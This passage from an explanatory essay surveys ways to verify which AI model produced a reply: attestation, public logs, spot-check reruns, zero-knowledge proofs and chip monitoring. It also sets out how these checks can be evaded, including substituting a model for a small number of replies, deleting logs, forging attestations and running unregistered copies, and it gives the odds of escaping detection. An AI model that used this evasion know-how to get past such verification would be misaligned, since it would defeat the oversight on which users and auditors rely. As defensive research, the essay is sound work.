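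Attestation covers the weights only if the software also hashes them while loading them. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey posted on GitHub, mentions one product that does this, Tinfoil's Modelwrap.

Secure hardware slows an AI far less than other ways of checking every reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, in which the secure mode reduced output by 2.9% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it served one. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

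Attestation is mainly vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to eavesdrop on a server's memory. They extracted signing keys from secure Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge attestations, including for machines with Nvidia's secure AI chips. An attacker has to open the server, which the company that owns the building can do but a remote employee can't. Attestation therefore protects outsiders better against a rogue engineer than against the developer's own leaders.

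### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combined hashes, logs and attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it. Those servers must first attest that they are running software recorded in a public log.

Apple publishes the software, along with the source code of some security-critical parts, and lets outside researchers run it on their own Macs. They can confirm that a published version matches its log entry and look for ways it might leak what users type. Apple has offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. If Apple released a version that secretly kept users' requests, it would have to record that version in the public log.

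But Apple designed the system to protect privacy, and confirming that it does not keep users' questions doesn't show researchers whether its answers are fair. Apple also makes the chips, writes the software and controls the keys used to certify each server. Apple says an outside observer monitors how it enrols new servers, which helps, but users have to trust that arrangement too.

### Checking one reply in a hundred

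A checker can test replies after the fact by running the registered model again. Nobody needs to recheck every reply. Suppose the chatbot gives a million replies in the week before the election, and a checker reruns 1% of them, picked at random. If 300 of the million came from a substituted model, the checker has a 99% chance of missing each one, so the chance of catching at least one is:

> 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

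The result would be the same if the company substituted 300 replies in ten million, though the checker would have ten times as much work. The result depends heavily on how many replies are substituted. If the company substituted only 20, perhaps for a few influential journalists, it would have an 82% chance of escaping detection.

The calculation assumes that the records are complete. A company that deleted the 300 false replies before the check would always pass. To prevent this, the company should have to log a hash of every conversation before it learns which ones the checker will pick. Each user's app could then confirm that the log includes that user's conversation.

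It also assumes that the checker can reliably tell whether a reply matches. This is hard because a language model run twice on the same question may not produce exactly the same numbers. AI chips round their results, and the rounding changes with the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other people are using the chip. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and with it the rest of the reply.

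Suppose the comparison wrongly rejects one honest reply in 1,000. Among 10,000 rechecked replies, the checker would expect about ten false alarms and only three real substitutions. If the comparison also missed half the substitutions, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95% to 78%.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a better comparison, in which the company and the checker use the same random numbers, so an honest rerun should choose nearly the same words. According to Song, the method almost perfectly distinguished a full model from a version compressed to four bits per number.

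Rerunning 1% of replies adds roughly 1% to the computing bill. Access is a greater difficulty, because the checker needs the secret weights and the users' private conversations. An auditor or a sealed machine could have both, but the public can't. People without the weights can compare the general pattern of a chatbot's replies with samples from the genuine model, but Song reports that such tests fail when the company uses a different model for 20% of replies or fewer.

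### Proving a reply without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof of output lets anyone with an ordinary computer verify a model's computation without access to its weights. The company records the intermediate numbers in the computation and commits to them with hashes. It then answers mathematical checks on random combinations of those numbers, which a false computation would almost certainly fail. The company can't choose easy checks because the hashes determine which ones it must answer. Random masking hides the weights.

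Until recently, proving an AI reply was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* cites an estimate from *TOPLOC*, another 2025 paper on checking AI replies, that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a far faster prototype called FlashProve, which its researchers tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

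*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Registering the weights takes 39 minutes, and one registration covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

Two other prototypes from November 2026 make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a long reply but doesn't hide the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's project, works with models as companies normally run them, whereas the other two prototypes require a special version that uses only whole numbers.

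| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights | 0.6 billion weights for a full-strength proof |
| Proving compared with answering | About 72 to 94 times the chip time | 41 to 50 times as long | About 103 times as long |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden | Exposed after about 20,000 proofs | Hidden by design, though the formal argument is unfinished |
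| What could slip through | By default, it checks only one token | The whole-number version is somewhat less accurate than the original | By default, it tolerates errors in just under half the computation |

Solberg, whose system Sable competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve checks only one token of a reply by default. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard, and it still accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Solberg also acknowledges that Sable loses some accuracy. Its whole-number model chooses the same next token as the original only 86% of the time, although both may choose sensible ones.

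With this much overhead, a company could prove a random sample of its replies. Proving 1% of them with FlashProve would add about 72% to 94% to its computing. Having a checker rerun the same replies would add only about 1%, but the public would have to trust the checker. Solberg puts the cost of one Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a disputed medical or legal answer but adds up to an enormous sum across billions of casual ones.

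*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, which checks random paths through the model instead of the whole computation. Committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation. But the method reveals the weights along each path and assumes that a substituted model's internal numbers will be measurably different.

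Song's design would help with the election chatbot because the company also registers its hidden system prompt. In a test on the 0.6-billion-weight model, the checker accepted the honest reply and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including one with an altered prompt. The check would therefore expose the engineer's extra line, but not a slanted line that the company had registered from the start. Song also says the design does not protect against someone who runs the whole model honestly and then changes a few words of the reply, which may be enough to mislead a voter.

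Song's system can apply a stricter check, but rejecting replies with errors in a tenth of the computation, instead of half, raises the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as long.

Outsiders also have to trust that the programs do what the mathematics requires. FlashProve's developers proved its main security properties with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. New attacks could also weaken the cryptography. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks found by an unreleased Claude model, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither attack breaks the hash functions FlashProve relies on, but a system meant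 to last for decades should make its hash functions easy to replace.

### Proving where the weights came from

A proof of output takes the finished weights as given, and those weights may already contain a secret loyalty. Outsiders need evidence about training to examine how it got there. The company can register its data, training program and random numbers, and save copies of the model at regular stages. A checker can then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matches the later copy. In later training, the model often attempts tasks and is graded on them, so the records must include those attempts and their grades.

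A checker who repeats training sees the data, which may include private or commercially valuable text. Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the data hidden, but they are far from practical for a large training run. In tests on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove part of the training work for a single 512-token piece of text. Registering the largest model's weights took about another half hour.

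A large developer may train a model on ten trillion tokens. At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, proving the entire run would take about 80,000 years on the same equipment, and longer for large developers' models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Many machines could share the work, but for now any proof of a large run would have to cover only a sample of the training.

Sampling works less well for training than for replies, because a small amount of tampering can affect everything the model later does. If someone corrupted 100 training steps and a checker repeated 1% of all steps, the checker would have a 63% chance of repeating at least one corrupted step. With ten corrupted steps, the chance would be less than 10%.

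Even a complete proof would show only which documents and grades produced the model, not whether they were harmless. But it would stop a company from giving auditors a clean dataset and training on a different one. This matters because auditors have had more success finding planted loyalties by examining training data than by questioning the model.

### The right model with the wrong orders

A company could use all six tools honestly and still run a harmful chatbot. If its chief executive had the model trained to favour one candidate, the hashes would match, the machines would attest that they were running the right software, and every reply would pass its check. As with the warheads, the checks compare a model with a reference, and somebody else has to judge whether the reference is acceptable.

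Fujimoto and Benz write that nuclear arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, whereas nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but experts don't yet agree on what the results prove.

Knowing which model people are using still makes other checks more useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' conclusions to lapse when the system changes, and a public log would show when it changed. An evaluator who tested one set of weights could confirm that customers were getting the same set. A court could establish which prompt produced a harmful answer, if the company had kept the original text that was hashed.

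### Copies that nobody registered

A proof about one copy of a model can't show that no other copy exists. A thief could run the weights in another country, or the company's leaders could keep an unregistered version for themselves, and neither would appear in the log.

Monitoring computing power offers a partial answer, because AI chips are easier to count than files. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that each fingerprint came from a declared training run. Authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large undeclared stock.

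Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and its registered work accounts for 98,000 of them. Inspectors would want to know whether the other 2,000 were broken, idle or training something in secret. A larger secret project would leave more chips unaccounted for, which would be harder to explain.

Monitoring works better for finding secret training than for finding a secret copy of a model in use. Anthropic's researchers ran the 400-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s for their comparison with FlashProve. For a company with 100,000 chips, eight are 0.008% of the total, far too few to stand out in its accounts. Monitoring might reveal a hidden copy serving millions of people, but probably not one helping a single executive.

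The technology is also unfinished. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on how to verify AI development, researchers discussed physical sensors as well as cryptography and secure chips. A sensor on a power cable has the advantage of not relying on the chip's own record of its work.

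### Whoever holds the signing keys

Critics of attestation object that it moves trust from the AI developer to the chipmaker. Anyone who obtained the chipmaker's main signing key could make a false machine look genuine for every customer at once. A government might order the chipmaker to help it, or an insider might sell the key. The chipmaker also earns its money from the AI companies whose machines it vouches for.

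The objection is strongest when the developer and the chipmaker are the same company. Google designs TPUs and uses them for its own models. If Google alone vouched for its chips, outsiders who used an attestation to check Google would still be relying on Google's word.

Moving trust from the developer to a chipmaker can still be an improvement. To deceive the public, a developer that uses another company's chips would have to corrupt the chipmaker or break into the hardware, and either is harder than changing a statement on its own website. The chipmaker could also split its signing key among several independent holders and record every use of the key in a public log, so that no one person could secretly forge a machine's identity.

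Outsiders who don't trust the chipmaker at all could combine attestation with zero-knowledge proofs, which don't depend on the chipmaker's keys. The company would attest to every reply and prove a random 1% of them. If it used forged attestations to pass off another model's replies as its own model's, then after 300 false replies there would be about a 95% chance that it had been required to prove at least one of them.
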